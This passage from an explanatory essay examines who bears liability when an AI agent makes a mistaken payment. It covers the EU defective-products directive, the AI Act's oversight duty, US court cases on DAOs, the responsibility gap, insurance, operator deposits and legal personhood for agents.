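The EU's new rules on defective products don't require a victim to prove carelessness, but they would not help with a loss like Bob's either. The rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected that date from 9 December. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Online platforms can also be liable for defective products sold through them, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

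However, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces the list from the original proposal: death or injury, harm to property, and loss of data not used exclusively for professional purposes. The final directive covers broadly the same kinds of damage, and purely financial loss is not enough. If a faulty agent deleted a European owner's family photographs, the owner might have a claim, but a mistaken payment destroys neither property nor data. A deleted private key would be a harder case, because the key is data and the owner can't access the tokens without it.

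The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Someone who loses data because of a hobbyist's free, open-source agent therefore has no claim against the hobbyist under the directive.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems classed as high-risk, such as software that assesses whether a person qualifies for credit. An agent that decides which applicants get a loan could therefore fall under this duty, while one that buys nails or trades tokens for its owner generally would not. Where the duty applies, people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system, but they don't have to approve every transaction. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit assessment.

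### When a decentralised project causes the loss

Bob may find it harder to identify a defendant if the fault lies in a smart contract run by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs a project through votes by token holders. A DAO may have no registered company, and its members may be anonymous. Three American cases show how far courts have gone in holding such groups responsible, although none involved an AI agent.

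The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for operating an illegal trading platform. The CFTC (2023) reports that the court held the DAO to be a "person" under commodity trading law, so it could be liable for breaking that law. The court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading. It also ordered the DAO and any company hosting its website to shut the site down, which let the regulator act without identifying every token holder.

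The Ooki DAO judgment is a weaker precedent than it may seem. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that the DAO never appeared in court, so nobody argued its side at the final stage. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, outside groups had earlier submitted arguments about whether the regulator had properly notified the DAO of the lawsuit, but the court found the notice valid because the regulator had sufficiently alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association.

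The judgment was against the DAO as a group and did not make every token holder pay the penalty. In a separate administrative order, the regulator found the project's founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California looked further at who might count as a member. Lido pools users' ether, stakes it and keeps part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its LDO tokens on an exchange in April and May 2023, sold them at a loss in June, and sued, alleging that they were unregistered securities. A company that appeared on Lido's behalf argued that Lido was just autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because, according to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, more than 70 employees, and token holders who voted on decisions.

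Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to. Each partner can be liable for everything the partnership owes. Two of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and an Australian island territory, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought LDO tokens. The judge let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly continue because the complaint alleged that they had taken part in management or planned to. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged no comparable role for it.

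The judge was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so he had to assume that Samuels' allegations were true. He did not find that Lido was a partnership or decide who its partners were. Later evidence might limit the partners to the founders, or extend them to everyone who had voted or even held a token. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* describes a similar ruling in 2023 that bZx DAO could face a lawsuit as a partnership.

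The third case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, was about sanctions, though people sometimes cite it as putting smart contracts beyond the law. The US Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide its origin, for allegedly laundering money for North Korea and others. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024, holding that the service's unchangeable contracts were not "property" under the sanctions law because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them.

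The ruling did not decide whether the people who write, publish or use such code can be liable for the harm it causes. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning would not seem to apply where a DAO keeps some control over its service, as many do. Token holders who vote to let an AI system set interest rates, and can vote to remove it, have kept that kind of control. If the system causes wrongful liquidations, their position is closer to that of Lido's investors than to that of Tornado Cash.

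### The same payment with one fact changed

Suppose Bob had set a $100 cap, but a bug in the wallet let the $50,000 payment through. His order was for $50, the shop's listed price. The payment is still Bob's act, but the shop should return the extra $49,950. If the shop had honestly failed to notice the overpayment and had already spent some of it, it might keep that part. Bob could then claim whatever he couldn't recover from the shop from the wallet provider, for breaking its promise to enforce the cap, unless the provider's terms validly limited such claims.

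If Bob had never set a cap, his claim against the shop would be just as strong, because carelessness doesn't usually prevent someone from recovering a mistaken payment. His claim against the wallet provider would be much weaker, since the provider had offered him the protection he needed. If the provider had offered no cap, he could argue that the design was negligent, but the law restricts claims for financial loss.

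Bob would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised that the agent "never sends more than $100 without your approval" when the limit was only a sentence in the prompt. He could then claim that he relied on a false statement when he connected his wallet. Courts are more willing to award damages for financial loss caused by misrepresentation than by carelessness, and the developer's terms would not protect it from a claim of deliberate fraud. Bob would need a copy of the advertisement as it stood when he signed up.

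The effect of the recipient's knowledge depends on what went wrong. If the shop noticed the overpayment the next morning and then spent the money, it could not claim to have acted in good faith, and in some places keeping the money would be a crime. If Bob's agent had instead agreed to a price of $50,000, it would not matter under the majority's approach in *Quoine* that the shop noticed the next morning, because only knowledge before the contract counts. A seller who expected the faulty order and deliberately let the sale go through would be in a much worse position.

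An anonymous developer could owe Bob as much as a well-known company would, but Bob would not know whom to sue. He could only pursue the parties he could identify, such as the shop, the wallet provider or a platform that had sold him the agent. An anonymous recipient would be a greater problem, because Bob could not find the person who owes him the money. Owners are therefore safer choosing an agent from a supplier with a legal address and enough money to pay a claim.

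### Whether there is a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. It seems unfair to blame their makers and users for behavior they can't predict or fully control, yet there is nobody else to blame. AI agents appear to fit this description well. Bob didn't choose the $50,000 payment, his agent's developer didn't program it, and the company that trained the model didn't know about his roof.

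One reply is that people chose to give the agent authority and decided how to limit it. Mavrou describes two agents that spent 11 days in a loop, asking each other for clarification, and ran up a bill of more than $47,000 for online services. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the loop, but the team that deployed the agents could still have capped their spending. A cap of $500 a day would have kept the bill to $5,500. Rodrigo Coelho, whose company Edge & Node investigated the case, thinks the team that deploys the agents is responsible for the outcome. He compares an uncapped access key to a corporate credit card without a spending policy.

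The case for holding people responsible is strong when a simple limit would have prevented the loss. They can be responsible for exposing $50,000 to an unpredictable system even if they did not foresee its particular mistake. The UNCITRAL guide similarly starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output.

The reply is less convincing when several people each assumed that someone else had set the limit. The model provider warned that its model could make mistakes, the agent developer relied on the wallet to block large payments, the wallet provider left customers to set the limit, and Bob thought the product was safe when he bought it. Each made a choice, but none seems to deserve all the blame. Daud Jawad, a security engineer whom Mavrou interviewed, calls responsibility in such situations "a grey area" that several parties usually share.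 A contract or a law could remove much of this uncertainty by stating who must set the limit.

It also matters whether the gap concerns blame or compensation. The law often makes people pay compensation without proof of fault, as the EU does with manufacturers of defective products. A legislature could likewise make the developer or the wallet provider liable when an agent loses money. This would compensate owners even when nobody deserved blame, though it would probably raise prices and might drive free products off the market.

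Victims find it hardest to get compensation when nobody controls the agent any longer. The person who released it made a choice and may well deserve blame, but after several years that person could be untraceable, and there would be no current operator with a duty to pay. When an ordinary agent makes a payment, the law is fairly clear about whose act it is. The more serious problems are the restrictions on recovering financial losses and the difficulty of finding someone who can pay.

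### Insurance, deposits and legal personhood

Insurance would let owners share the cost of rare errors. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $500 per owner per year, so an insurer would have to charge each owner at least $500 plus its own costs. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $500,000 in total, and if the errors are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is below 1%.

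But agents that run the same software can fail together. If a faulty update caused 300 of the owners to lose $50,000 each on the same day, the claims would total $15 million, or 30 years of expected losses. An insurer would probably limit its total payout for a single fault and require spending caps. Insured owners might also become careless, so the insurer could make them pay the first few thousand dollars of each loss. For small payments, a cap of $100 makes insurance almost unnecessary. Insurance would be more useful to a business whose agent has to make large payments, since a cap that allows a correct $50,000 payment also allows a wrong one.

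Another proposal is to require whoever runs an agent to put down a deposit and to forfeit it for misconduct. An operator who could gain G by cheating, and who faces a probability p of being caught, has a financial reason to stay honest only if the deposit D satisfies

p × D > G

assuming that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught. For a gain of $50,000 and a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000. It can't deter honest mistakes by the model, although it may encourage the operator to test the agent more carefully.

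A deposit can also compensate the victim if the contract pays it to them instead of destroying it. This helps even if the operator is anonymous, because the money is already in the contract. However, a $500,000 deposit covering 1,000 customers would give each victim of the faulty update only about $1,667. Covering every customer in full would require a $50 million deposit.

Someone also has to decide whether the operator should lose the deposit. A smart contract can check whether a payment exceeded a signed limit of $100, but a person or an AI oracle would have to judge whether the agent chose a reasonable supplier. Deposits therefore work better for breaches of precise rules than for disputes about judgement.

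Some people propose making the agent a legal person, as the law does with companies. It could then own its wallet, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, which could help victims when the developer and owner are unknown. The UNCITRAL guide rejects the idea for contracts and treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

Making an AI agent a legal person would not ensure that it could pay for the losses it causes. If the agent held $1,000 and owed someone $49,950, that person would recover about 2%. The agent's developer and owner might also escape liability by arguing that only the agent was responsible. A legislature could require each agent to carry insurance or hold a large reserve so that it could pay for losses, but it could impose the same requirements on the owner or developer without making the agent a person. People who want to limit their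 liability for an agent can already have a company own it, and a court can hold that company responsible for what the agent does.
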